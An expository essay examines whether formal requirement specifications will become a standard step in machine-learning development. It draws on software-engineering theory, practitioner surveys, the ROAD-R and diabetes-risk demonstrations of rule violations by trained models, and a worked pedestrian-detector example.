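# Will formal requirement specifications become a standard step in machine-learning development?

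## Requirements and specifications in ordinary software

In software engineering, a requirement is something people need to be true in the world once a system is in use, and a specification states what the system itself must do for that to be true. Requirements engineering is the branch of the field concerned with finding requirements, writing them down and making sure they are the right ones. A specification can be a paragraph of English, or it can be a formal specification, which is a formula in a language with exact syntax and meaning. Given a formal specification, a computer can help prove that a program meets it on every possible input. The techniques for doing this are called formal methods.

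To build a program that spots pedestrians, a machine-learning team collects labelled pictures, trains a model on them and reports how often the model gives the right answer on pictures that were not in the training set. The team does not write rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Some researchers argue that such teams should first write down what the model must satisfy, often on the grounds that software engineers specify before they build. The comparison has some merit, but most ordinary software has no formal specification, and some of it has no written requirements at all.

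### Why working code can fail its purpose

The standard account of how requirements and specifications fit together comes from a series of 1990s papers by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including implementation bias (describing a problem in a way that needlessly favours one solution). Their account starts by separating the machine (a computer running the program) from the environment (the part of the world around it), and says that requirements describe the environment. For example, someone who orders a control system for a lift wants the lift to arrive when a passenger presses the button, and doesn't care what happens in the controller's memory.

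A machine and its environment interact only at a few points. The lift controller receives button presses and sensor readings, and it can switch a motor on and off. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls these shared phenomena and allows a specification to mention nothing else, because a programmer cannot write code that responds to an event the machine never registers. The position of the lift car is not a shared phenomenon. To conclude that switching on the motor will make the lift arrive, developers need facts about the environment, called domain assumptions, such as that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds once the motor runs with its polarity set upwards.

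Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write Zave and Jackson's relation like this:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so R is true in every situation where D and S are both true. Jackson, who writes E (for environment) instead of D, insists that R must follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment. Any other fact the argument needs belongs in D, where somebody can see it and ask whether it is true.

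An office door with a keypad shows how this can go wrong. The example, from the draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), consists of four statements when spelled out a little further than in the original.

- R: everyone who comes in through the door is authorised to be in the building.
- S: the lock opens only when someone enters a valid code.
- D1: nobody comes in without opening the lock themselves.
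- D2: only authorised people know a valid code.

Anyone who comes in has opened the lock (D1), so they entered a valid code (S), so they are authorised (D2), as R requires. If an employee tells a friend her code and the friend types it, the lock opens exactly as S specifies, and an unauthorised person is in the building. The program has no bug. It would still pass every test, and a mathematical proof that it satisfies S would still hold. R is violated because D2 is no longer true. D1 fails whenever somebody holds the door open for another person. Easterbrook points out that the same system might do well in an office and fail completely in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their codes share them.

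Some requirements cannot be met by software alone. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write down formally, but no controller could satisfy it without different equipment, because an ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button or which one just left.

Not everyone in the field distinguishes requirements from specifications. Easterbrook notes that the 1998 IEEE standard on requirements does not. Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues (2019), in *The role of formalism in system requirements (full version)*, think the distinction cannot be absolute, because engineers break the requirements of a large system into requirements for its parts, and the further they go, the more the result looks like specification. The keypad is still hard to explain without the distinction.

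The same relation distinguishes verification from validation, which people easily confuse. Verification means checking that the program satisfies S and that S, given D, delivers R. Validation means checking that R is what people need and that D is true. Easterbrook observes that verification could be objective, and even automatic, if the texts were precise enough, whereas validation always involves somebody's judgement about the world.

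Easterbrook illustrates the gap between requirements and specifications with an aircraft. Pilots need reverse thrust to work on the runway and never in the air. The control software cannot directly sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, so in a simplified version of the design it relies on sensors that pulse when the wheels turn. The designers assume that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the plane overshot the runway and caught fire. Two people died. The accident had several causes, as Easterbrook says, but checking the software against its specification would not have exposed the false assumption.

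### One requirement at four degrees of formality

It is more useful to distinguish four degrees of formality in specifications than to call each one formal or informal, because projects adopt the degrees at very different rates. Here is the door requirement at each degree.

| Degree | The requirement for the door | How to tell whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Only authorised people should be able to get in. | Somebody's judgement |
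| Measurable requirement | In any month, at least 99.9% of the people who come in during office hours are on the staff list. | A guard, a list and a count |
| Executable check | A test program tries all 10,000 four-digit codes and fails if the lock opens for one that is not valid. | Run the program |
| Logical formula | □(opens → valid) | Prove it, with a machine checking the proof |

The box in the last row means "at every moment", so the formula means that whenever the lock opens, the code just entered is valid.

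Each version has a limitation. The measurable requirement replaces "only" with 99.9%, a number somebody had to choose. The test program gives an objective result, but it only tries each code in turn on a working lock, not every sequence of key presses. A proof of the formula covers every sequence, including the ones no tester thought of, as long as the mathematical description of the lock is accurate.

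The table also shows a less obvious change of subject, from people walking into a building in the first two versions to codes and a lock in the last two. Somewhere in the middle, the requirement turned into a specification, and meeting that specification satisfies the original requirement only if D1 and D2 hold.

This is typical, and Jackson has a good explanation for it. Engineers designed the keyboard so that there is no doubt about whether someone hit a key, whereas there can be doubt about whether one car hit another. Formal language is easy to apply where somebody has already removed such doubt, as engineers have at the computer's interface but nobody has in the world outside it. An engineer could write R itself in logic ("for every person, if that person enters, that person is authorised"), but would then have to settle what counts as entering. Jackson's own example is an airline system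 in which the term "flight" seems clear but leaves open whether a cancelled flight counts as one.

Rewriting a requirement at a different degree of formality can also change its content. Bruel and colleagues rewrite a rule for aircraft landing gear in several notations. In plain English, the rule is that if the pilot pushes the handle down and it stays down, the gears will eventually be locked down and the doors closed. One of the restricted forms of English they review allows only one subject per requirement, so they split the rule in two: if the handle is down, the gears eventually lock down; and if the gears are locked down, the doors eventually close. The second requirement applies whatever the handle's position, which the original did not demand. In Relax, another near-English language, "eventually" becomes "as early as possible". That may well be closer to what a pilot wants, because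 "eventually" sets no deadline in temporal logic.

So writing a specification formally raises questions that a writer of ordinary English can leave unanswered. Whether answering them is worth the effort depends on the project, and most teams have decided that it is not.

### What software projects write down

The best figures on requirements practice come from NaPiRE, an international series of surveys. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (Wagner and colleagues, 2018) analysed answers from 228 organisations in 10 countries, gathered in 2014 and 2015. Organisations could select more than one way of documenting requirements. Free-form text lists were the most common, at 42%, followed by use cases in a semi-formal notation such as UML diagrams, at 39%. Lists in constrained text, such as the "As a..., I want to..." sentences of agile teams, were used by 35%. Formal notations, which have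 a mathematical basis, were much less common: 18% of organisations used them for data models, 12% for requirements lists, 10% for use cases and 5% for models of goals. Wagner and colleagues counted a practice as common only if they could be 95% confident that more than a fifth of organisations followed it, and none of the formal ones met that threshold.

Even those figures are probably too high. The researchers themselves invited the organisations, which may have favoured firms with some interest in the subject, and each respondent decided what to call formal. *Practitioners' Perspectives towards Requirements Engineering* (2023), a smaller survey that asked about named languages, found that only two of 84 practitioners reported using a formal verification language such as Alloy, TLA+ or VDM to analyse requirements. That result is likely a better guide to how common machine-checked specifications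 are.

In the same survey, about 64% of respondents specify requirements always or much of the time, nearly a third do so occasionally, and 5% never do. Although the top reason respondents gave for writing requirements was to communicate them precisely, about 35% use only natural language. Among those who analyse their requirements for errors, 61% do so only by reading them.

Ordinary software development also lacks a strong common standard for requirements. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards* (2021) found that about 47% of the requirements engineers and business analysts who responded did not know ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the core international standard for requirements engineering. Those who use standards mostly do so by choice, and much less often because an employer, customer or regulator requires it.

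In the NaPiRE data, 54% of organisations put figures on their non-functional requirements (how fast, secure or easy to maintain the software must be), while 38% describe them without figures. Wagner and colleagues suspect that respondents were mostly thinking of speed, which is easy to measure, and that a question about security or maintainability would have produced different results.

Ordinary software development is strong in testing. Only 6% of the organisations said they do nothing to align their tests with their requirements, while 53% define acceptance criteria and 50% check that the tests cover the requirements. *Generative AI for Specifications*, from the formal verification company Galois, calls concrete test cases the most common kind of specification in engineering practice. On that view, a programmer who writes "given this input, expect this output" has specified the program's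 behaviour for that one input. This is a fair description of many projects, where any precise statement of the program's behaviour is in the test files.

People say they are willing to use formal proof. Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals, half of them practitioners and consultants in industry, for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2018). *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), a study at the engineering company Bosch, reports that those respondents were inclined to use formal methods given sufficient training and tool support. That is a demanding condition, and being inclined to use formal methods is not the same as using them regularly.

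### Where proof is routine, and what it costs

There are important exceptions. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, says that engineers now "almost routinely" use formal verification for complex microprocessors, separation kernels (small operating-system cores that keep programs apart), real-time operating systems, fault-tolerant algorithms and cryptographic libraries. Avionics is another exception, where certification rules encourage formal verification. The article strongly favours formal verification but still describes it as "not widely used".

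The products on that list change slowly, many other systems depend on them, and a single fault can be ruinous. It is also fairly clear what they should do. An encryption routine, unlike a web shop, has a mathematical definition before anyone writes code for it.

The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its code meets a formal specification. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) puts the effort at 20 person-years and reports that AI is now reducing the effort such work takes. The 20 person-years of expert work covered only the kernel, not the software that runs on it. Few companies have a component that would justify the expense.

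Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has taken a different approach. An article in Communications of the ACM cites work by Chong and colleagues (2021) on model checking within the company's normal development workflow. A model checker is a program that explores the states a piece of code can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. The article also cites Rungta's 2022 conference paper, *A billion SMT queries a day*. An SMT query uses an automatic solver to check whether any values could make a given formula true. To show that a bad outcome is impossible, an engineer describes it as a formula and the solver finds that no values satisfy it. At that volume, nobody is writing proofs by hand. People build the tools and state the properties, and each further answer then takes computer time. The properties can also be narrow. A partial specification, which rules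 out a particular kind of misbehaviour and leaves the rest open, takes much less work than a full account of what a kernel should do.

Stating the properties also takes a lot of work. The article estimates that a coordinated effort to write 8 to 10 large, reusable specifications for the basic parts of the world's software would take 100 to 120 person-years. It also maintains that errors are at least as common in specifications as in code, and that even verified software can contain alarming bugs, because a specification always approximates the system and its surroundings. As in the office door example, a proof establishes that the program satisfies S, but not that D is true.

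The comparison with ordinary software therefore supports less than the people who make it tend to assume. A machine-learning team that copied the typical software project would have some prose requirements, a few numerical targets and a lot of automated tests. To get formulas and proofs, it would have to copy a small group of unusual projects. In most of those, the developers had the advantage of knowing exactly what correct behaviour was.

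### The machine-learning pipeline and the missing step

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes the current standard machine-learning pipeline as having five steps.

1. Data curation: the team collects data, cleans it, sometimes enlarges it artificially, and evaluates its quality.
2. Model creation: the team designs and builds the model.
3. Model training: the team fits the model to the data and chooses its settings, often by trying them out on a separate validation set.
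4. Model testing: the team measures performance, ideally with several metrics and several test sets.
5. Model deployment: the model goes into use.

In practice, teams go back and forth mostly between creating the model and training it, mostly to raise the score, and they tend to leave the dataset as it is. Giunchiglia and colleagues say that good performance on the chosen metric is often the only requirement. A metric is part of a measurable requirement, but the team may not have set a threshold below which it would refuse to ship, or stated the conditions under which the score should hold.

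In what Giunchiglia and colleagues call the pyramid model, a specification step comes before data curation and is connected to all five later steps. The requirements would determine what the data must include and which labels an annotator may not combine. Designers could build some of them into the structure of the model or into the quantity minimised in training. Testers would check each requirement individually, alongside the overall score, and whoever runs the deployed model would know which properties must still hold when the incoming data changes. If something unexpected happened at any point, the team would check whether the requirements were suitable, and then whether the data was representative. Giunchiglia and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect that all requirements are known in advance or stay fixed, so the list doesn't have to be right at the start.

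In terms of D, S ⊨ R, formal specification involves more work in machine learning than in an ordinary software project. Bennaceur and colleagues explain that a learned system's behaviour comes from data, so S is often underspecified, and that the domain assumptions, D, often go unstated. A programmer can look up in S how the office lock should treat a wrong code. For a pedestrian detector, the nearest thing to S may be a folder of labelled pictures, and D is whatever was true when someone took them.

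## The case for specifying a model before building it

Giunchiglia and colleagues introduced the pyramid model in a 2023 paper subtitled *A Manifesto* and later published a revised version in a journal. The paper is mostly argument, supported by two demonstrations. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. When a model misbehaves, it breaks a requirement, and people often knew that requirement before anyone collected data.
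2. A high score for accuracy, or for whatever metric the team chose, does not reveal whether the model meets the requirement.
3. Nobody should expect a model to meet a requirement that its developers ignored while they collected the data and built the model.
4. So the requirements should come first and shape every later phase.

The first step is trivially true if "requirement" is defined broadly, because every wrong answer then breaks the requirement to give right answers. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite a March 2018 accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside any designated crossing. The car did not brake. Everyone already knew that it should not hit people, and writing that down would not by itself have enabled its software to recognise a pedestrian. A rule about outputs would also not have exposed the fault in Covid-19 detectors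 that had learned to tell adults' chest scans from children's instead of detecting the disease, because the fault lay in the data.

The argument needs something more specific: rules that developers can state in advance and that a program can check without knowing the right answer.

### Following one rule through the process

An example is the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. In the pyramid process, the team would write this rule down before collecting any pictures. The labelling tool could then stop offering "green" once an annotator had chosen "red", which would save time and prevent mistakes. During training, the rule would help even with unlabelled pictures, because "red and green" is wrong whatever the picture shows. Testers would count how often the model breaks the rule. If it does, Giunchiglia and colleagues allow the team either to reconsider the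 rule or to have something outside the model handle violations.

In the pyramid diagram, the later a problem appears, the longer the path from the failure back to the requirements and the data. The length of the path represents the cost of the repair.

In a specification, accuracy is one of several requirements, and they can conflict. A more complex model may be more accurate but harder to explain or verify. Writing both requirements down lets developers see the conflict before anyone pays for training, though they still have to resolve it.

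In the journal version, Giunchiglia and colleagues go further and maintain that requirements should ideally be formal. A formula has a single meaning, and general-purpose software could build any formula of a given kind into a model, so researchers would not have to invent a new method for each rule. They expect the tools to come from their own field, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. (The computer scientist Ion Stoica and colleagues make a parallel argument about systems built on language models.)

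Eleonora Giunchiglia told Computer Vision News (2022) that she wanted deep learning to have a requirements phase, as standard software development does. She needed a dataset with requirements to do this, so she and another group of colleagues made one.

### Six video models and 243 rules

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) builds on an existing set of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long, filmed from a car in Oxford. Annotators had already drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels. Ten labels are for the type of object, 19 for its action (including a traffic light's colour) and 12 for its location.

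The team added 243 rules in propositional logic, a simple formal language that joins statements with "not", "and" and "or". The traffic-light rule looks like this:

¬Red ∨ ¬Green

It means "not red, or not green". Of the 243 rules, 214 have this form and forbid two labels from occurring together. Most of the others restrict who can do what. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Two rules require every box to have at least one agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

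The team left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people do not always follow it. The Uber accident shows why leaving it out matters. A car designed to assume that pedestrians follow the rule would be most dangerous to those who break it.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six leading video-recognition models on the data in the ordinary way. For each box, a model gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the label applies if its score exceeds a threshold that the user sets. At every threshold the team tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, at least 89% of predictions broke at least one rule, according to the manifesto (the ROAD-R paper says more than 90%). At a threshold of 0.9, the share reached 99%. All six models sometimes labelled a traffic light both red and green. One model labelled a light red and, one frame later, labelled the same light both red and green.

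This is good evidence that a model's score does not reveal violations, because the RCGRU model detected road events better than the C2D model yet broke the rules more often. It is weaker evidence for the manifesto's stronger claim that models with very high performance break known rules. The six models scored between 27.6 and 30.8 out of 100 on the standard measure of detection, at the more lenient of two settings. The task is hard and these were strong models for their time, but it is not surprising that models with such scores got combinations of labels wrong.

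The 89% is also less alarming than it sounds, because many of the violations may be omissions, where no label cleared the threshold, rather than contradictions such as a light labelled both red and green. Most predictions broke about two rules, and a box with no labels breaks exactly two, the ones that require an agent and a location. Omissions are probably the main reason the share was so high at the 0.9 threshold.

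Some of the rules describe the labelling scheme more than the road. One forbids a cyclist to brake, because the dataset's "brake" label is meant for vehicles with brake lights. Another forbids a traffic light to be red and amber together, as British lights are just before they turn green. The annotators must have given each light one colour, since the team kept only rules that every label in the dataset obeyed. A model that correctly reported both lamps would count as breaking the rule. A program could perfectly verify predictions against this rule, but the rule would fail validation because it misdescribes real traffic lights.

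Keeping only the rules that the labels satisfied also meant dropping some good ones. Nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, but some annotators had labelled something as doing both, so the team discarded the rule. In the pyramid process, the team would have written the rule before labelling began, and the labelling tool would have caught the mistakes. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe the work of writing all 243 rules as negligible compared with labelling the videos.

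### Ten diabetes predictions for each patient

The manifesto's medical demonstration rests on a rule that is much harder to dispute. Anyone who develops diabetes within five years has also developed it within six, so a patient's six-year risk cannot be lower than the five-year risk. If T is the time until the patient develops the disease, then

P(T ≤ n) ≥ P(T ≤ m) whenever n > m.

(Giunchiglia and colleagues write that the longer-term risk must be greater, which is slightly more than the definition guarantees.)

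They used data from UK Biobank, a study of around 500,000 people who enrolled in England, Wales and Scotland between 2006 and 2010. They selected participants aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes and took the same 18 features as QDiabetes, an established risk calculator. Then they trained separate models to predict the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. They used logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and XGBoost, which, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

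Predicted risk fell at least once as the period grew longer for about 20% of patients with logistic regression and random forests, and for over 99% with XGBoost and neural networks. Accuracy was again a poor guide to violations, as random forests had the fewest but were the least accurate method at the five-year horizon.

These percentages count every patient whose predicted risk falls at least once, however slightly. Nothing connects the ten models, and each patient's predictions have nine chances to fall from one year to the next. If each step independently had a 40% chance of a fall, 99% of patients would have at least one. A chance of between 2% and 3% per step would be enough for 20% of patients to have one. The falls can also be tiny. Giunchiglia and colleagues plot the predictions for two patients, on charts that go up to a risk of only about 3% for one and 0.6% for the other.

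In the 2023 version, Giunchiglia and colleagues concede that the direct real-world impact is "likely limited" in this example. In the journal version, they replace that sentence with the observation that even such a specific rule currently needs its own loss function or model design, and they conclude that developers need automatic tools for building requirements into models.

The example still better illustrates what an early requirement could change. A team that had written the rule down would have had good reason not to train ten unconnected models. It could instead have used a method that cannot break the rule, such as the regression model for survival times that the statistician David Cox published in 1972.

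In both demonstrations, researchers checked models from the ordinary pipeline against a rule, so neither tests the pyramid process. They did not compare teams that specified first with teams that didn't, so we can't tell from the results how many violations the process would prevent or what resources it would take. A later NeurIPS competition, *ROAD-R 2023*, asked entrants to build the best model they could from partly labelled data and, in a separate task, to produce predictions that comply with the rules. The organisers supplied the rules, so the competition didn't test the work of specifying them either.

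### Tasks that nobody can fully specify

People turn to machine learning largely because they cannot write down how to do a task. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of animals. The program is presumably correct if it recognises a dog as a dog and a cat as a cat, but it is extremely difficult to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog. Anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. If that is right, writing the specification first seems to require solving the task first.

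Bollig's own reply is that developers can formalise plenty of other properties. A classifier should be robust, so that a small change to a picture does not completely change the answer. A model that decides who gets credit should be fair, in the sense that it ignores applicants' sensitive features. These are partial specifications, and so are the ROAD-R rules, since none of the 243 describes what a pedestrian looks like.

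The reply works, but partial specifications can be very easy to satisfy. A program that labelled every box "pedestrian, moving away, on the left pavement", regardless of the video, would satisfy all 243 rules. A program that gave every patient the same slowly rising risk of diabetes would never break the rule about time. Such rules are useful only alongside a measure of accuracy, which is how the manifesto treats them.

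Such rules are also easier to find for some models than for others. The rules in both demonstrations compare several outputs about the same thing, such as two labels for one box or two forecasts for one patient. A model that picks a single animal from a list gives only one output per picture, so its developers would have to compare its outputs for different pictures, as the robustness property does. The manifesto's claim that similar considerations apply in most fields is plausible for models with many connected outputs, but two examples are weak evidence that it holds for other models.

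### What a late fix costs

Giunchiglia and colleagues justify putting requirements first by saying it is well known in software engineering that the later a team takes requirements into account, the more the system costs to repair. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation for this effect to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm and related works. The book's data came from large systems of the 1970s, and one of its charts shows repair costs rising about a hundredfold on larger projects before the software is delivered. A 2004 report listed nine sources for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book was based on real project data.

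They then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. These are the times for errors introduced during the requirements phase.

| Stage at which the team fixed the error | Median time (minutes) | Time exceeded by the slowest 10% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
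| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

Fixes in the last two rows took two to three times as long as those in the first, far short of a hundredfold increase. Fix times also varied so much that none of the differences between stages was statistically significant.

The study is limited because all its projects used the Team Software Process, a method with a lot of planning, review and inspection, developed at the institute where two of the researchers worked. The teams removed 44% of their errors before they began coding. Late fixes may have been easy for them because they had been careful early on, in which case we could learn little from the data about teams that skip requirements. The projects were also mostly small, typically six people working for about two months, and the data stops at delivery. Menzies and colleagues say the effect may persist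 in high-assurance software, the manifesto's main concern, but they have no evidence either way.

The study also did not measure the cost of relabelling data or retraining a model. ROAD-R hints that this cost can be high. When some labels broke a sensible rule, the team dropped the rule instead of correcting the labels, partly to keep the dataset compatible with the earlier version. The old saying might therefore be truer of machine learning than of the projects in the study, but that is a guess, and "well known" is too strong.

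### Whether the proposal is new

Floris van der Hengst, one of the manifesto's three reviewers, criticized it in a signed review that the journal published online. Van der Hengst called the pyramid "very general" and short on novelty, since many published models of the machine-learning lifecycle are already cyclical and many already mention requirements. Van der Hengst also asked where anyone had proposed the "performance-driven" pipeline that the manifesto opposes, given that the manifesto itself mentions lines of research on fairness, robustness and explainability, and said that both demonstrations rely on existing work. The other reviewers mainly wanted a clearer link to neuro-symbolic AI and more about earlier attempts to build knowledge into neural networks.

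Giunchiglia and colleagues responded by adding references and a longer account of how their process differs from existing ones. They argue that some pipelines designed for large companies leave requirements out. Others include only requirements about data and scores, such as a minimum number of examples, or requirements that nobody can formalise, such as that the model should be robust. (Bollig lists robustness among the properties people can formalise.) Formal requirements, where they do appear, normally come at the testing stage, when a failure may force the team to start again. Giunchiglia and colleagues also changed "any" to "many" in the introduction's claim about the knowledge available in application domains. The journal accepted the paper.

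Limiting the proposal to formal requirements makes it more original but weakens the comparison with ordinary software. In the ROAD-R paper, Giunchiglia and colleagues predict that specifying requirements "will become a standard step" in machine learning, as it is in any software development. That comparison is fair for prose requirements and numerical targets, but not for logical formulas, which few ordinary software projects write.

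### Violations that do no harm

A developer may accept that models break known rules but doubt that this matters. The diabetes predictions, for instance, are easy to fix. Whenever a longer-term risk comes out lower than a shorter-term one, a program can replace it with the highest risk predicted for any shorter term. This takes a line or two of code and no retraining.

The ROAD-R predictions take a little more work to correct. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest set of label changes that would satisfy all 243 rules, which took about a millisecond at most. Changing as few labels as possible made every model slightly less accurate, but the loss disappeared when the team took into account how reliably the model predicts each label.

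A repaired prediction is consistent but may still be wrong. If a model labels a traffic light both red and green, the solver has to remove at least one of the colours, and it may remove the correct one. The contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake about that light, and a program can detect it on the road without the correct label. If the software repairs the prediction without flagging the contradiction, the car loses a reason to slow down.

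In the manifesto, Giunchiglia and colleagues expect the system controlling a vehicle to have some way of handling predictions that break the rules. They ask why the people who build the vision model ignore the rules if the whole system has to follow them anyway. The ROAD-R paper contains part of an answer, which is that a company may already have a model, possibly one whose insides it cannot see, and want it to comply without changing it. Someone there still has to write the rules, but they can do it long after training.

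## Turning a vague request into a checkable requirement

A team rarely receives its requirements in a usable form, whether it writes its rules before training or long afterwards. Someone asks for a system that will "detect pedestrians reliably" or "classify the proposals by theme", and someone else has to work out what would count as success. The traffic-light and diabetes rules needed almost none of this work because they follow from what the labels and the time periods mean.

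### What machine-learning teams write down

Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), in *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, analysed survey responses from 188 practitioners in 25 countries. Respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as both the most important and the most complex phase of a project. They also most often named problems in this phase as the main cause of failed projects. Only 11% said that requirements engineers deal with requirements in their organisations, compared with 56% for project leaders and 55% for data scientists (respondents could choose several roles).

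Notebooks were the most common place to document requirements (37%), followed by user stories (36%) and requirements lists (30%). A notebook is an interactive document in which data scientists mix code, results and comments, so a requirement may be a remark next to a chart. About 17% said their projects do not document requirements. The hardest parts of defining requirements were managing customers' expectations (67%), aligning requirements with the data (57%), resolving conflicts (39%) and coping with changes (36%).

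These figures are less exact than they look. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 37.1% to 37.6% for notebooks, which is far too narrow for a sample of this size. The interval seems to describe the average of 1,000 simulated resamples, whereas ordinary sampling error would be about seven percentage points either way, so the survey doesn't show whether notebooks are more common than user stories. Kalinowski and colleagues also recruited through partner companies and social media, and they collected the answers in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (Alves, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) reports separately on the 72 respondents who worked in Brazil, of whom 47% used notebooks and, again, 17% documented nothing.

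Customers' expectations are hard to manage if customers cannot interpret a model's score. Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. One said that customers "don't understand the performance measures". Another described a program that looks for errors in a dataset where 10% of the entries are wrong. If the program always answers "no error", it is right 90% of the time without finding any of the errors.

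The first data scientist had more success with a measure called lift, which compares a model with random choice. Suppose women between 20 and 40 make up 15% of a population. If 60% of the people a model picks belong to that group, its lift is 4, because it does four times as well as picking at random. A customer can understand that, but still has to decide whether a lift of 4 is enough.

### How a Brazilian text classifier acquired its requirements

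*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traces a single project from January 2025 to March 2026. Brazil's national participation platform had collected over 60,000 public policy proposals from citizens, and an AI team set out to sort them by theme so that officials could report on them and respond. Nobody had settled what counted as a theme, whose vocabulary the themes should follow, how accurate the sorting had to be or who would judge it.

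The researchers collected 43 artifacts: 10 issues and 15 code commits from the project's repository, 6 notebooks, 5 presentations and 7 sets of meeting notes. They then interviewed six people from the project, including the director of the government body that owned the platform. They counted as a requirement any condition the system had to satisfy to be accepted, integrated or used, even if no one had written it down. After merging different wordings of the same need, they had 95 requirements and criteria.

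The team had explicitly stated only 38 of these, or 40%, in an issue or a meeting note. Ferreira and colleagues call the 38 "formalized", but even a sentence of ordinary Portuguese counted. None of the 38 was among the 17 success criteria, which define what would make the project worthwhile.

The most important requirement was the list of categories. The team started with topic modelling, a technique that groups similar texts without one. A dictionary of categories passed between the team, the moderators and the government body, and when it seemed nearly finished, someone rejected it as "not at all what I want, from a business point of view". The team eventually adopted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The director thought it was the best one available but not a good one, and complained that it used the administration's language rather than that of citizens.

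At first the team used the vocabulary's terms to guide the topic model. The team then judged the model's topics by the same terms, which were also part of the reason it switched to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. None of this was recorded in a requirements document.

People discovered other requirements when they tried to connect the parts. The product team expected three categories with scores for each proposal but received only one category. The AI team had developed the model on graphics processors, which the production servers did not have, so the model had to run on ordinary processors.

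The project never had a shared threshold for accepting the results. One participant expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined it. Domain experts examined a sample and judged it "still very far off", without saying how far. Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that the supervised classifier went into production on the platform or that anyone checked whether it helped officials.

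They say that most of the requirements emerged after modelling had started. They give no count, but their dates fit the claim. Of the 95 requirements, 36 date from the first phase, which already included topic modelling, 57 first appear in later phases, and two have no phase. But these dates only show when somebody first left a trace of a requirement, and that person may have had it in mind for months.

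This is one project, and the first author, a machine-learning engineer on the team, conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis, although a second researcher reviewed the coding. Other researchers might have divided the same material into 60 requirements or 150. The project was also unusual because the AI team proposed the work itself, and officials approved it without making it a priority. A customer who had ordered and paid for a classifier might have had clearer demands from the start.

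### From "detect pedestrians reliably" to a number

Suppose a company wants a camera-based pedestrian detector for a car that drives through a town at up to 36 km/h. The figures for this car are invented. To turn "detect pedestrians reliably" into a checkable requirement, the company has to make at least five decisions.

The company has to define who counts as a pedestrian. The definition should include someone walking and exclude a face on a poster, but the company also has to decide about people in wheelchairs, children on scooters and people pushing bicycles, like the woman whom the Uber test vehicle killed. Annotators need the definition before they start drawing boxes, because a later change may mean going through every picture again.

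A program can't check whether a requirement's conditions are met if they are described only as "good visibility." *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) handles this better by defining the conditions for an intruder detector as ranges of values that a program can measure in the image. For example, an object covers between 20 and 400 square pixels, and the image's average brightness is within a set range. Some of these ranges are translated from real-world conditions, such as distance and light.

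**Which metric?** Imagine a test with 100 pedestrians, each visible in 20 frames of video, and two detectors that make different mistakes.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Misses 5 people in all 20 frames | Misses each person in 1 frame |
| Correct detections | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) | 1,900 of 2,000 (95%) |
| People found | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Both detectors get the same score on the usual metric, which counts frames. But detector A would miss five people entirely, while B misses each person for a moment.

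Counting people found at least once is better but still not right, because a detector could find everybody only in the last frame before the car hits them. The company needs to work out how early the detector must find them. At 36 km/h the car covers 10 metres a second. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 10 metres, and if the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 5 metres first. The detector therefore has to find people while they are at least 15 metres away.

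The company can calculate this distance from the car and the road, without training a model. It depends on a domain assumption about the brakes. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, the distance is 25 metres.

The company also needs a metric for false alarms, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every frame would find everyone in time but prevent the car from ever moving.

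To choose a threshold for the share of people a car must detect, the company has to estimate how often people appear in the car's path and how many misses it can accept. At a 99.9% detection rate, a car that encounters 1,000 people in its path each year would miss one of them on average. The threshold also affects how many people the test has to include.

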